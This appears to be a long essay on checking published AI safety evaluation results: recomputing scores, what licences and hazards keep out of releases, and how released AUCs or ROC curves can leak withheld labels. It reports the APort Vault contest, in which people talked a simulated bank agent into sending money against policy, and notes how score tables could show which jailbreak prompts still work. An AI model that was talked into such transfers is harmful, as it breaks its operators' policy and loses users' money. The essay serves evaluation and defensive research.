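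Many safety evaluations use a judge model to decide whether a response is harmful, and recalculating the scores does not check the judge's decisions. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *EHR-BENCH*, which tests twelve models on twelve recruitment tasks in Chinese, such as drafting job descriptions and ranking candidates, for a total of 144 scores. Their release includes the test data, prompts, scoring code, saved results for each sample and a manifest of file hashes.

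The validator recomputed all 144 scores from the saved results. The largest difference from the published scores was 0.011 on a 100-point scale. The paper prints scores to two decimal places, so rounding them can explain a difference of at most 0.005. Rounding in the saved component scores may account for the rest. The difference is too small to change the overall ranking, where the closest two scores are 0.09 points apart.

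The match means less for the two writing tasks. The score for a job description, for example, is 60% character-level overlap with a reference text and 40% a judge model's rating. The validator reads that rating from the file without running the judge again, so it can confirm that the team weighted and averaged the ratings correctly, but not that the ratings were reasonable or that the judge would give them again. Outsiders cannot regrade the answers either, because the release includes the component scores for these tasks but not the full texts. Yang and colleagues also withhold the experts' item-level records.

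A team can preserve more of the judging stage by saving every vote. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that build spreadsheets for valuing companies. Its benchmark, GAUGE, has 56 criteria. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 23 of them, voting 0, 1 or 2 in each of five rounds per criterion. The most common vote becomes the score, and a tie goes to the lower score. The release inventory lists a file with all five raw votes for every judged criterion, so anyone can recalculate the judged scores without paying for new model calls.

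If the votes on a criterion are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the tie between 2 and 1 goes to the lower score, 1, which is worth 60 points out of 100. If ties went to the higher score, the criterion would get all 100 points. Readers need the raw votes, not just the final verdict, to test how much such a rule matters and to see which verdicts were close.

The votes come from a single judge, however, so adding them up in a new way can't show how much the results depend on the choice of judge. When Lu and colleagues tested the judge's consistency, a result based on five votes differed from its usual verdict 2.2% of the time. They also gave 96 spreadsheets to GPT-5.6-sol, a judge from another company. It matched the original judge exactly on only 73.5% of the criterion scores and was about five points stricter, though the order of the agents stayed nearly the same. These figures measure different things,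 but they suggest that the choice of judge matters much more than chance variation in one judge's votes.

Votes alone are also not enough to recompute an agent's total, because eight automatic checks can cap it. One spreadsheet met 96% of its criteria, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years, so its score could not exceed 40. An agent that produces no usable spreadsheet gets zero for that task. One agent finished only a quarter of its tasks and ranked 8th on those, but 22nd once the failures counted. The inventory therefore lists the scoring rules, the caps and a ledger of every run, including failed ones. Approved researchers will be able to obtain many of the commercial spreadsheets under an agreement. For now the inventory only describes a release, because Lu and colleagues have postponed the links until a later version of the paper.

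### Exact matches from the same code

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge models. Four models each read 200 handwritten prescriptions three times, for a total of 2,400 runs. A scoring function compares each field of a model's answer, such as a drug's name or dose, with a human transcription. A second program regroups the stored field scores into four measures: correctness, hallucination, willingness to attempt difficult fields, and performance on messy handwriting.

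The team's tests reproduce the stored field scores bit for bit, and when the team rescored one full batch, every record's results matched the first pass. Each record includes the version number of the scoring rules, and the team never pools records from different versions. This is a sensible precaution for any team that improves its scorer during a study, because a file that mixes old and new scores looks normal.

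These matches show that the code gives the same answer twice. An outsider would have difficulty checking more than that, because Somil and colleagues deliberately give the exact constants and tolerances only in the code. The paper does not link to the code, the predictions or the transcriptions.

Some of the printed figures would benefit from an outside check. The text defines the main correctness score as an average over prescriptions, with each prescription counted equally. The caption of the results table calls it a pooled score, which would give more weight to prescriptions with more fields. Another table lists the same values as means, so the text is probably right, but a reader with the field scores could check in seconds. The hallucination table lists 1,771 fabrications for GPT-5.6 and 16,722 asserted fields, which suggests a rate of 10.6%, but the printed rate is 8.91%. The team explains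 that the rate uses a separate count of errors, which is not in the table, so the reader cannot recompute the rate.

### Hashes and summaries without the records

Some papers offer much weaker evidence in a similar form. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (Schelpe, 2026) reports that a system from the company Corbenic AI solved all 180 problems with each of four language models. The system stores solution methods that have passed a check and applies them to new inputs. Schelpe publishes the SHA-256 hashes of 41 result files, but the files are available only under a non-disclosure agreement, and the report deliberately omits the method. Its table of evidence marks the company's own results as "banked, hashed".

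Someone who signs the agreement can use the hashes to check that the files are the ones Schelpe hashed at publication. The hashes don't show that the files are correct, and a reader can't calculate the reported 180 out of 180 from them. If a file is short enough to guess, a reader can also confirm the guess against a plain hash, a weakness that keyed commitments address. Schelpe also offers a public website where anyone can try the system as it behaves now, but visitors can't use it to recompute the reported score.

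Politis and Pappas (2026) report the one safety-related case and are more open about its gaps. Their paper, *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, studied a system that trains a language model partly on an untrusted cloud server and mixes real data with decoys to keep the server from telling them apart. An earlier privacy test had passed, but it had examined only the data sent to the server for processing. The training signal returned afterward, the gradient, was exactly zero for every decoy, which identified the real rows in all 4,096 batches of each main run.

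Their appendix classifies the results by what an outsider can do with the release:

| Result | What the release allows |
|---|---|
| Nine audit runs and the calibration of the privacy measures | Regenerating the results from released summaries with released code |
| Main leak estimates and tests of the fix | Displaying the released summaries again; the raw predictions remain on the team's computers |
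| Check with a second scoring program | Reading a report of the check |
| Complete record of the training messages | Seeing the hashes and a list of contents |

The second scoring program matched all nine main values to within a millionth of a percentage point. However, Politis and Pappas did not release the program or the predictions it used, and they note that its author was not from an independent group. They label the result "recorded verification only". Other teams could provide this kind of table with little effort. Readers would then not have to check each file to learn which results are reproducible.

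### Building a verifier

The short program below applies the useful checks from these packages to the two invented detectors. It reads a table of scores and a file, `printed_figures.json`, that holds the expected hash, the number of rows and the three figures from the paper.

```python
import csv, hashlib, json, sys
from fractions import Fraction

def fail(reason):
    sys.exit("FAIL: " + reason)        # stops with an error status

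paper = json.load(open("printed_figures.json"))
raw = open("scores.csv", "rb").read()

# 1. Is this the released file?
if hashlib.sha256(raw).hexdigest() != paper["sha256"]:
    fail("hash differs")

# 2. Are the rows and columns as expected?
rows = list(csv.DictReader(raw.decode("utf-8").splitlines()))
if len(rows) != paper["rows"]:
    fail("wrong number of rows")
if set(rows[0]) != {"item", "label", "score_A", "score_B"}:
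    fail("wrong columns")
if len({r["item"] for r in rows}) != len(rows):
    fail("duplicate item")
if {r["label"] for r in rows} != {"harmful", "benign"}:
    fail("unexpected label")
for r in rows:
    for col in ("score_A", "score_B"):
        if not 0 <= float(r[col]) <= 1:
            fail("score missing or out of range")

# 3. Recompute from the items.
def auc(col):
    pos = [float(r[col]) for r in rows if r["label"] == "harmful"]
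    neg = [float(r[col]) for r in rows if r["label"] == "benign"]
    points = sum(2 * (p > n) + (p == n) for p in pos for n in neg)
    return Fraction(points, 2 * len(pos) * len(neg))

a, b = auc("score_A"), auc("score_B")

# 4. Compare with the paper, which prints three decimals.
for name, value in (("auc_A", a), ("auc_B", b), ("gap", a - b)):
    if abs(value - Fraction(paper[name])) > Fraction(1, 2000):
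        fail(name + " does not match")
print("All figures match")
```

The hash check comes first because a mismatch in a later check is hard to interpret if the reader may have the wrong file. The expected hash should also appear in the paper or somewhere else the team cannot change unnoticed. Otherwise, someone who edits the scores can update the hash to match.

The second step catches faults that don't cause an error in the metric function. A duplicated row gives one item extra weight, and a missing row changes the AUC slightly. The expected row count should come from the evaluation plan, because a count taken from the finished file will always match. Where a study has several raters or repeated runs, comparing whole files for duplicates is also worthwhile, given what happened with the three expert forms in *StrictPRMBench*.

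Failed outputs need rows too, and a rule for scoring them. In one of the ranking tasks of Yang and colleagues, the model GLM-5.3 returned an invalid list for 43 of 361 groups. Each of these counts as zero, which gives the model a score of 84.9, the lowest of the twelve. Leaving those groups out would raise the score to about 96.4. Refusals need particular care when a team adapts such a program to safety. The recruitment benchmark excludes two refusals by another model from the scores. In a test with harmful requests, a refusal is usually the desired response, so excluding it would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

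The third step has to start from the items, because a program that only reads and prints a stored AUC has the same weakness as the old scripts that only displayed tables. For the fourth step, someone should copy the expected values from the paper. A file that the analysis code generates may agree with the code but differ from the published table, as happened with one point in a figure in *StrictPRMBench*. The tolerance is half a unit in the third decimal place, the largest difference that rounding can cause. By the same standard, a difference of 0.011 between scores printed to two decimals would fail, and the team would have to save more digits or justify a wider tolerance.

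A mismatch should stop the program with an error status, because a warning is easy to miss and automated systems usually check only the status. Before release, the team should also confirm that the verifier can detect a mismatch. The team can swap the labels of two items with very different scores, update the hash to match the altered file and rerun the program. If the program still reports a match, the comparison is not working. Checking the interval on the gap would also require the bootstrap settings and any grouping of the items.

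### Why a second implementation helps

A team could skip most of this work by releasing its own metric code and asking readers to run it. That would catch a changed file, a typing error in the paper or a dependence on one computer, but not a mistake in the code, which each run would repeat.

In the earlier example of benign items renamed "safe", every rerun would give detector A the same wrong AUC of 0.125. A second programmer working from the definition of the AUC would get 0.875 and discover the error at once.

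The recount in *StrictPRMBench* found two errors that rerunning the original code would have reproduced. The first was in what the bootstrap resampled, which made the intervals too narrow. The second was in another table, where the code calculated two rates on different sets of questions but calculated the difference between them only on the questions both sets shared. The printed rates therefore did not subtract to the printed difference, which a reader could have found by doing the subtraction by hand.

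For the second program to be independent, its author should work from the written definition without looking at the original code, and preferably use different libraries. This also tests whether the definition is complete. If it leaves out the rule for ties or missing scores, the second programmer will have to ask, as other readers would. A disagreement does not prove that the original is wrong, because the new program may contain the mistake or use a different but reasonable definition. Both programs also read the same labels and scores, so if someone marked a harmful request as benign, they will produce the same wrong AUC.

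## What licences, hazards and hidden test sets keep out of a release

Published score packages leave out many of the texts behind the scores, and a team's reason for leaving a text out affects which other fields it can still publish. A licence may forbid copying a prompt but not publishing the row number the team gave it. Hidden test questions have to stay out of training data, but nobody gains much by training on a column of scores. A team that treats all of this as restricted will probably withhold more than it needs to, including the labels and scores that an arithmetic verifier uses.

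### APort Vault

Uchibeke (2026) released an unusually large set of records with *APort Vault*, though it has a few specific gaps. Between March and August 2026, Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into sending money against its policy. The contest produced 4,371 usable attacks. Uchibeke replayed each one against 14 models, using both the attacker's last message alone and the whole sequence of messages. Uchibeke ran each of these replays with and without a program that checks every transfer against the policy before it goes through. Of the 244,776 planned evaluations, 225,964 finished.

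Three of the five policy levels allow some recipients and forbid others. At those levels, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 evaluations without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, so readers have good reason to recompute these figures.

The release has a row for each of the 225,964 evaluations, with the model, the policy level, the attack category, the model's tool calls, the recorded outcome and the combined verdict of two judge models. It also includes the policies, the scoring code, the analysis script and the attack texts, which contestants agreed to make public when they registered. Uchibeke withholds the contest software, the judge prompts and the signing keys, arguing that a working attack system poses a different risk from the attacks alone. The release omits the transcripts of one model, GLM-5.3, because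 of the terms of its provider, Z.ai.

| Figure | What the public rows give |
|---|---|
| Transfers to forbidden recipients (140 and 0) | Exact match |
| Payment requests, and whether the recipient was on the approved list | Exact match |
| Successful payments at the three restricted levels | 34 too few |
| Successful payments at the level that permits none | 390 too few |
| Each judge's original verdict, the reason for each refusal, the turn on which a payment happened, whether the check would have allowed it, and cached tokens | Not available |

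All the missing payments come from GLM-5.3. The 390 must also come from evaluations without the check, because the check blocked every payment at that level. The benchmark defines a forbidden transfer at that level as any successful payment, so the number of successful payments should equal the number of forbidden transfers. The recorded outcomes still add up to 5,362 forbidden transfers, but a reader who counts successful payments will find 4,972, or 7% fewer. For the other 390 rows, the reader has to accept the recorded outcome without seeing the payment behind it.

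Uchibeke's script marks missing tables as unavailable, which is better than printing a figure that disagrees with the paper. One passage in the paper says that agreement between the judges can't be recomputed without private data, but another lists it among the figures anyone can check. The paper also says that readers can check every count in its main tables, but those tables include the successful payments.

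### Terms on model outputs

Uchibeke does not cite the clause that keeps the GLM-5.3 transcripts private. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) also subject API customers to the Additional Terms for API Services, so a team has at least two documents to read. The restriction may apply to the API service and not the model, since Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 gives commands for running the model on one's own server. If the model's licence allows it, an outsider could replay the public attacks on their own server and publish the new transcripts, though these would differ from the originals.

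Other providers' terms restrict competition. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid customers to use output to "develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". Models that classify data are exempt if they are "not distributed or made commercially available to third parties". Databricks, which offers the Kimi models, forbids using "any output thereof" to build or improve a competing product. For Anthropic's models, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* bars customers from using the service to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

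These clauses restrict what people build but don't cover publishing transcripts for research. Uchibeke withheld only the GLM-5.3 transcripts, although the study also tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

The clauses don't mention scores either, and a score's status depends on how the team produced it. It is the researcher's own measurement if a program compared an answer with a key, but it is model output if a language model wrote "0.8" as its estimate of harm or voted 2 as a judge. If someone trains a safety classifier on a file of these model-written scores, OpenAI's exception seems to allow it as long as the developer doesn't distribute the classifier. Under the Databricks wording, the training might be a breach if the classifier competes with Kimi, even though the file contains no prose.

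A release should therefore name the model or program behind each score and the service the team used to access it. Uchibeke called every model through its own provider, so the Databricks terms would not have applied to the Kimi transcripts. A team that ran the same evaluation through Databricks could be bound by them.

### Licences on the source data

A dataset licence may prevent evaluators from releasing the labels that readers need to compute an AUC. Evaluators create the scores themselves, but the labels and categories are often columns in the licensed file. If the licence forbids redistributing any part of that file, publishing only the "harmful" and "benign" labels, without the prompts, might breach it.

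The team could publish its scores beside hashes of the items and let licence holders add the labels from their own copies, much as the *PIDS-Bench* release does with text. But then only licence holders could run the verifier. It would be simpler to ask the dataset's owner for permission to publish the label column, which has little value without the text.

Licences can also cover text that the team wrote itself. A translated or paraphrased prompt is plainly derived from the original, and a judge's rationale may quote the original at length. If a licence restricts "derivatives" without defining them, a cautious lawyer could even object to a table with one score for every licensed item, although the table contains none of the original text.

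Organisers who collect new material can settle in advance whether they may release it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* reproduces the notice telling contestants that their interactions could be "used for research purposes, and potentially open-sourced by the competition organizers". The organisers later published the chats under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse.

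### Hazardous material

A team often has to remove the hazardous parts of a field and keep the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how the reports that developers publish with new models should describe tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A report earns one point, half a point or none on each of 28 criteria, which range from the threat a test addresses to the conclusions drawn from the results.

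Under one criterion, the developer should provide at least one example item with an answer, but may redact major parts of both. McCaslin and colleagues give a mock question about enhancing a pathogen, with the pathogen and the trait redacted. Four protocol steps are redacted from the sample answer, but their length is given as about 600 words, and a note places the question at the 54th percentile of difficulty. Readers can tell how demanding the test is without learning how to do anything dangerous.

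Developers can leave out other sensitive details without losing points if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. The report must confirm that they did so and include a statement from that party. Readers then rely on the outside party for those details instead of on the developer alone.

The standard covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well. The checklist includes summary statistics, uncertainty and the number of runs, but not per-item scores, so a report could satisfy every item and still leave readers unable to recompute the headline figure. Omitting per-item scores seems a missed opportunity, because a column of zeros and ones with arbitrary row numbers would reveal very little about a pathogen.

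Sometimes the danger comes from a combination of fields. A list of old prompts for getting around a model's safeguards may be harmless, but if it includes current scores, an attacker can see which prompts still work. Identifiers also need care, because some gated datasets let visitors see the names of files they can't open, and a file named after an attack reveals its subject.

Some information is hazardous only for a limited time. *aip bench*, a dataset of security flaws in software that AI agents use, replaces one field in a row with a note that it is "withheld until coordinated disclosure concludes (2026-10-04)". Coordinated disclosure gives a program's maintainers time to fix a flaw before the details become public. The same row still includes the suggested repair, which is to require the caller's identity for every tool call. An attacker could work out much of the flaw from that repair,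 so a team that withholds one field should check what the neighbouring fields reveal.

### Personal data

Contest entries and real conversations can contain names, addresses or medical details. Uchibeke dropped seven submissions for this reason before replaying any attacks, so the published totals and the released rows cover the same set. If Uchibeke had removed them only at publication, a verifier would have reported a mismatch in the counts.

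If the team removed all identifiers, outsiders couldn't recompute the intervals. One contest session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers, and Uchibeke resamples whole sessions to compute them, so each row needs a session code. The code can be random, and the team doesn't have to publish the username behind it. Model outputs and judge rationales need the same inspection as prompts, since either may repeat a name that the team has removed from the prompt.

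### Hidden test sets

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles designed to be new to them, divides its tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for its leaderboard of commercial models, which means sending the tasks to outside companies. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which ARC Prize uses for its competition.

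For its first two benchmarks, ARC Prize publishes model outputs, costs and individual task scores from public testing. It requires companies to agree not to retain semi-private tasks but acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have become known.

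That test works better for some versions than others. On the first benchmark, the public tasks are easier, so a leak would raise the lower, semi-private score and narrow the gap. On the third, the public tasks are harder and ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher, so a leak would widen the gap. Before accepting an outside submission, ARC Prize requires the two scores to be within 10, 3 or 15 percentage points of each other, depending on the version. The effect of a modest leak could easily fall within the 15-point limit.

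Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, make a similar division for a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages. They publish the prompts, grading procedure and results but keep the live test sentences and scoring notes private. They also release ten to twenty grammar sentences per language that they wrote for the test but never used.

The companies whose models take the test can still see the sentences, even though the public can't. Some of these companies don't promise to keep inputs out of training, and Burkert and colleagues don't replace the sentences over time. They point out that a model receives only the sentences, not the labels marking them as correct or faulty. This limits what a model could learn from a leak, although a company could pay linguists to label the sentences.

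Burkert and colleagues accept that outsiders can't rerun the test, but argue that readers can trust the scores because professional annotators agreed with the judge models. This agreement supports the translation grades, but not the grammar scores, which don't come from those judges, or the arithmetic.

The team could make the grammar arithmetic checkable at almost no risk. Its metric, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for guessing, and it depends on only four counts. Half the sentences contain errors. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 78% of the faulty sentences and passed 58% of the correct ones. For 100 sentences that means 39 errors caught, 11 missed, 29 correct sentences passed and 21 wrongly flagged:

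```
(39 × 29 − 11 × 21) / √(60 × 40 × 50 × 50) = 0.37
```

The published score is 0.36. Rounding or averaging across languages could explain the difference. Publishing four counts for each model and language would show whether either does, without revealing any sentences.

### What each reason covers

The table shows which fields a team can usually publish under each kind of restriction. When an item falls under several restrictions, the strictest one applies.

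| Field | Source licence or provider's terms | Hazard | Personal data | Hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item text | Only if the licence allows copying | Harmless or redacted examples | With consent, or after removing details | Retired or unused items only |
| Identifier | Yes, if the team creates its own | Yes, if it doesn't describe the item | A random code | Yes, if arbitrary |
| Label | Unclear if it comes from the licensed file | Usually | Usually, unless it describes a person | Yes for harmful or benign; no for an answer key |
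| Category | Unclear if it comes from the licensed file | Broad categories | Broad categories | Broad categories |
| Model output | Depends on the provider, and on how much source text it repeats | Refusals usually; successful answers often not | After inspection | Usually not, since it may reveal the question |
| Judge rationale | As for model output, under the judge's own terms | Often not | After inspection | Usually not |
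| Score | Usually, though terms may not mention it | Usually, unless the prompt is public and still works | Usually | Usually |

Scores face the fewest obstacles to release, followed closely by identifiers. Labels are the most likely obstacle to reproducing an AUC. For a simple accuracy figure, the team can publish whether each answer was right and keep the answer key private. All this assumes that outsiders can't infer the withheld fields from the released ones, which is a separate risk.

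### Matching the claim to the evidence

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for how strong a claim a team should make if it has to withhold most of these fields. The rules would apply to papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that argue an advanced model is safe enough, for example because its dangerous abilities fall below some threshold.

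| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | An ordinary empirical claim |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, who issue a public statement | A strong but qualified claim |
| Claim-restricted | Nobody outside the team | Background only, and no claim that a model is safe to release |

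Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of one paper with three results, each handled differently. A rise in refusals from 71% to 94% on public prompts goes in the public tier. A claim that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts goes to the panel. Ninety days of monitoring without a serious incident can appear in the paper, but only as context.

The panel's confidential package includes the score for each of the 2,400 prompts. The team could often publish those scores, so the panel could spend its time on the prompts, the grading rules and the choice of threshold. That time would be scarce, because the proposed pilot covers at most five papers a cycle.

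Vishwarupe and colleagues answer several objections. They propose access logs, fixed terms and a ban on reviewing recent collaborators to address the worry that reviewers might leak material or favour a company. They answer the worry that companies would publish elsewhere by arguing that companies want the standing that peer review confers. I find this argument weaker, since companies already use their own reports to justify releases, and a conference rule would not apply to those reports. STREAM is designed for such reports, but it does not require a claim to be weakened when no outsider can examine the evidence.

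### Should hidden items become public?

Confidential review lets a few more people see the test items, but some researchers want everyone to see them, because test sets contain mistakes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) shows how to find some of these mistakes using OpenEval, an archive of item-level results. The researchers took 66 models' results on 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. For each question, they measured the correlation between the models' scores on that question and their scores on all the others. One question had a correlation of 0.84, so stronger models were much more likely to get it right. Others had correlations near or below zero, which can happen when a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong.

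They also examined a benchmark of simple deductions, such as working out which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. Its questions fell into three clusters that closely matched the correct answers, with nearly all the questions whose answer was "wolf" in one cluster and nearly all those whose answer was "sheep" in another. The models may have been partly guessing based on which animals usually frighten others, and an average score would not have shown this.

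Public questions, however, end up in training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a 2023 observation that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from one website and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems are a small sample, but the difference is hard to explain without some memorisation.

The item-level paper replies that developers can more easily filter public questions out of their training data, and that outsiders can investigate suspected cheating if they have the models' answers. Where the risk remains, the paper suggests withholding some items, giving access only to verified people, or publishing after a fixed delay.

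The filtering argument depends on developers wanting to filter, and the paper offers no experiment to show that openness reduces contamination overall. The three safeguards are more convincing, but each has a cost:

- A held-back set protects part of the test, but mistakes found in the public part don't correct the hidden part. Comparing the two also requires similar difficulty, which ARC Prize has managed much better in its second benchmark than in the others.
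- Verified access lets more people look for mistakes. It does nothing about exposure through testing, since the model's provider still receives every question.
- Publication after a delay works well for a test the team is about to retire. It comes too late for decisions already based on a faulty question, and it doesn't help with dangerous biology, which may stay dangerous indefinitely.

The evidence for openness also supports the smaller step of publishing a table of scores by model and question, under arbitrary identifiers, without the test itself. A team could then invite outsiders to flag suspicious items. The correlations on MMLU require only such a table, and the clusters of animal questions also came from scores. Someone with access to the test would still have to read each flagged question to find out what is wrong with it, and nobody could have explained the animal clusters without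 the answers.

Truong and colleagues propose a different compromise, in which a benchmark's content stays private but its design is public. They use "design" to mean the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They cite as an example the SAT, a US college admissions test whose publisher guards the questions but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They also point to the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which keeps the test images secret and publishes detailed reports on the results. The institute has no product to sell, whereas the company Scale AI, they note, runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to model developers, which gives outsiders less reason to trust what they can't see.

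They count the rule for matching answers to the key and the procedure for combining item scores into one number as private content, but elsewhere they list scoring methods as part of the public design. An arithmetic verifier can't work without the combining procedure, so a benchmark could follow the stricter reading of their advice and leave its headline figure uncheckable.

The proposal gives two reasons for hiding the scoring procedure. The first comes from economic models in which people spread their effort more widely when they don't know how each measure will count. A team can get this benefit without permanent secrecy by committing to a procedure with a published hash before the test and releasing the procedure afterwards. The second reason is Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes with a public formula. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model there and published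 only the strongest. A secret formula would not have prevented that, but a public record of all 27 results would have exposed it. Keeping questions and answer keys secret is sound, but the proposal would be stronger if the scoring procedure were always made public after the test.

### Substitutes for the missing text

When a team can't publish the text, it can often release a substitute. For licensed sources, this may be a script that downloads the original dataset and rebuilds the items, like the one in the package for typed decision models. The script works only while the source stays online. If the owner edits or deletes a text, a hash reveals the change but can't restore the old version.

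Sample items show readers what a hidden test looks like, but they can mislead readers about its difficulty. Burkert and colleagues chose the hardest grammar sentences for M-GATE, and most models did little better than chance on them. Models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on other sentences by the same linguists that had passed validation but were not selected for difficulty. Readers who judge the test by those other sentences could think it far easier than it is. STREAM asks developers to say whether an example is representative, but a difficulty percentile like the one in its mock question is more informative.

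Access by application suits material that some people may see but not everyone. Lu and colleagues plan to use it for many of their spreadsheets. An agreement can limit copying and require secure storage, and a team that doesn't want to hand over files may be able to let reviewers work inside a secure enclave. The public receipt should include the hash of the restricted file and explain who may apply and who decides, because access that the team alone can refuse is of little use to a reader who distrusts the team.

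## What released scores can reveal about withheld data

When a licence covers the labels, a team may decide to publish only its scores and its AUC. In a small test set, those two together can be enough to work out the labels. Suppose a detector gives four items scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the team reports an AUC of 0.75. There are 16 ways to label four items as positive or negative. Two of them put every item in the same class, which leaves the AUC undefined. The other 14 give these values:

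| AUC | Items that would have to be positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, or 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.67 | 2, or 2, 3 and 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 |
| 0.33 | 1, or 1, 3 and 4 |
| 0.25 | 2 and 4 |
| 0 | 4, or 1 and 4, or 1, 2 and 4 |

Only one labelling gives 0.75, so anyone with the scores can tell that the first and third items are positive. The example comes from Whitehill (2015), *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, which studies contests where entrants submit guesses and an automatic service, the oracle, reports their accuracy.

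When a paper compares two detectors, the second AUC can settle any labels that the first leaves uncertain. If the team withholds the labels of the eight invented items used earlier to explain the AUC, detector A's scores and its AUC of 0.875 leave two possible labellings. Both label h1 and h2 harmful and b3 and b4 benign, but they differ on the other four items. Under the wrong labelling, detector B's scores would give an AUC of 0.96875. The team reported 0.71875, so an outsider can rule that labelling out and label all eight items correctly.

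### How far label reconstruction goes

These examples are tiny, and most published attacks either need a lot of prior knowledge or stop working as the test set grows.

Whitehill's more practical attack requires the order of the scores, the exact number of items in each class and an AUC close to 1. In the worked example, 45 items are negative, 55 are positive and the AUC is 0.985. There are 2,475 pairs of one negative and one positive item, of which at most 37 are in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-scoring items were positive, at least 38 negative items would score above it, so all seven must be negative. By the same argument, the 17 highest-scoring items must be positive, so the attacker knows 24 of the 100 labels with certainty. Safety papers often print the class sizes, which contest entrants may have to guess. Rounding the AUC offers little protection. If the true value could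 be anything from 0.9845 to 0.9855, the attacker still gets 22 labels.

This attack requires a higher AUC on a larger set. With 371 items in each class, as in Bajwa and Poesio's larger deception set, it reveals nothing unless the AUC is above 0.997. The deception probes described earlier have AUCs far below that.

Whitehill's other attack needs no class sizes. The attacker starts with an estimated probability for each label, lists every labelling that fits the published AUC, and averages them, weighting each by its probability. In simulations with 16 items, this improved the attacker's guesses slightly on average, mostly when the starting AUC was near 0.5. But each extra item doubles the number of labellings to check. Whitehill also proved that the number of labellings that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with test-set size. For 400 items and an AUC of 0.75, the proof gives at least 4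 × 10¹⁷ such labellings.

*How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* shows, by counting the possible labellings exactly, that smaller sets can still be vulnerable. The method starts from a perfect ordering, with every negative item below every positive one. Moving a positive item down past one negative item adds exactly one misordered pair, so the method counts labellings by counting the ways to distribute these moves. The attacker needs the order of the scores, with no ties, and the AUC as an exact fraction. For an AUC of 1387/1440, or about 0.963, there are 657,488 possible labellings with 76 items but only 468,686 with 106. A computer can easily check that many one by one.

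The exact fraction also reveals the class sizes in this example, because 106 items can produce that AUC only if 16 are in one class and 90 in the other. If the labels are secret, the team should leave the exact count behind its AUC out of the receipt, even though it would help a verifier.

Further AUCs narrow the possible labellings, but a large test set requires many of them. For 400 items split evenly, a simple count shows that distinguishing every possible labelling would take at least 26 exact AUCs, and finding the right one would still take an enormous search. Attackers do much better if they can choose the scores used to compute each AUC. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) cites later work by Whitehill that recovers every label with at most two AUC queries per item.

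With log loss, a metric that penalises confident wrong probabilities, one query can be enough to recover withheld labels. Suppose an attacker submits probabilities for four items that correspond to odds of 2, 3, 5 and 7 to 1. The attacker can use the log loss to calculate the product of the odds of the positive items. If the product is 10, the positive items must be the first and third, since 2 × 5 is the only combination that gives 10. In *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) extended single-query attacks to any finite number of classes and developed variants that work with noisy scores and limited numerical precision. These attacks matter for a leaderboard that accepts outside submissions. A team that reports only its own detectors' log loss is much less exposed, because an attacker can't choose the probabilities.

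### The ROC curve reveals more

The ROC curve plots the share of harmful items a detector catches against the share of benign items it flags, as the threshold falls. When the threshold passes an item's score, the curve moves up if the item is harmful and right if it is benign. If the scores are public and have no ties, anyone with the exact curve can match its steps to the ranked scores and recover every label, in a test set of any size. A team that publishes scores but not labels should not publish the curve's exact points.

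Earlier work studied attackers who have the curve and part of the data. In *An examination of data confidentiality and disclosure issues*, Matthews and Harel (2013) simulated a medical test and tried to rebuild the missing records. They recovered the patients' exact disease statuses and the order of their test scores, but not the scores themselves. According to Whitehill, the simulation had 100 samples and the attacker already knew 90% of the labels.

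*Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2014) describes the extreme case, in which an attacker knows the entire test set except for one record. The attacker tries each possible label for that record and checks which one produces the published curve. This works for a test set of any size but recovers only one label. Few outsiders know that much about a hidden safety test, but someone who contributed most of the prompts might.

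### Linking a row to its text

Most score receipts include the labels, so no one needs to reconstruct them from the AUC. The greater danger is that someone will link a row to its hidden prompt. That person would then learn which requests get past a detector of harmful requests, or which questions from a hidden test set to train on.

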